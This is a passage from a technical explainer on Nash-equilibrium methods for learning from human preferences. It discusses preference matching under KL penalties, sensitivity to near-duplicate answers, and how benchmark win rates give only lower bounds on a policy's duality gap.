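They also prove that no smooth payoff of this kind can guarantee a unique Nash policy that achieves preference matching, even under Bradley-Terry. Preference matching requires a policy to reflect the division of opinion exactly, for example by answering A 60% of the time if 60% of people prefer A to B. Their games have no KL penalty, however. With a KL penalty, the log-odds payoff, a uniform reference model and λ = 1, the Nash policy under Bradley-Terry is proportional to exp(r(y)), which gives exactly 60% and 40% in this example. A real reference model is far from uniform, though, and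 would shift these proportions towards the responses it makes more probable.

Near-copies of an answer are a smaller problem. Halpern and colleagues note that adding one can change the maximal lottery, however close the copy is. The dual gap is less sensitive, because if the new answer's win probabilities are all within ε of the original's, a rival that uses it gains at most ε more than before. The old Nash policy therefore still has a gap of at most ε.

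Developers who want to represent several viewpoints have other options, such as training separate reward models for different groups, offering users a choice of answers, or adapting the model to each person. With a personalised model, they could measure regret against each user's own preferences and would no longer have to compromise between users who disagree.

### What benchmark scores reveal about regret

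Experiments with language models usually report win rates. Nan and colleagues, for example, prove bounds on regret and the duality gap but report their language-model results as improvements on benchmarks. Lee and colleagues measure Max-Best-Response regret over 10,000 rounds, but on synthetic problems with 20 or 40 items, where the best response can be computed directly.

A benchmark tests a policy against only one rival, so its win rate gives a lower bound on the dual gap for those prompts and that judge, but not an upper bound. For example, the MPO checkpoint had a 53.6% win rate over the Nash-MD checkpoint in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, so the Nash-MD checkpoint has a plain dual gap of at least 0.036, apart from sampling error. We can't infer anything about the MPO checkpoint's gap from this result, because some untested rival might beat it easily.

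Stronger rivals give more informative lower bounds, and some of them need no training. Suppose the judge always prefers the answer with the higher score and there are no ties. A rival can draw four answers from the policy it is playing against and submit the best one. The policy's own answer wins only if it is the best of five independent draws, which happens 20% of the time. Under such a judge, any policy whose answers vary enough to avoid ties has a plain dual gap of at least 0.3, whatever its benchmark score. Real judges are less consistent, so the gap would be smaller, but a developer could measure this rival's win rate with a few thousand comparisons.
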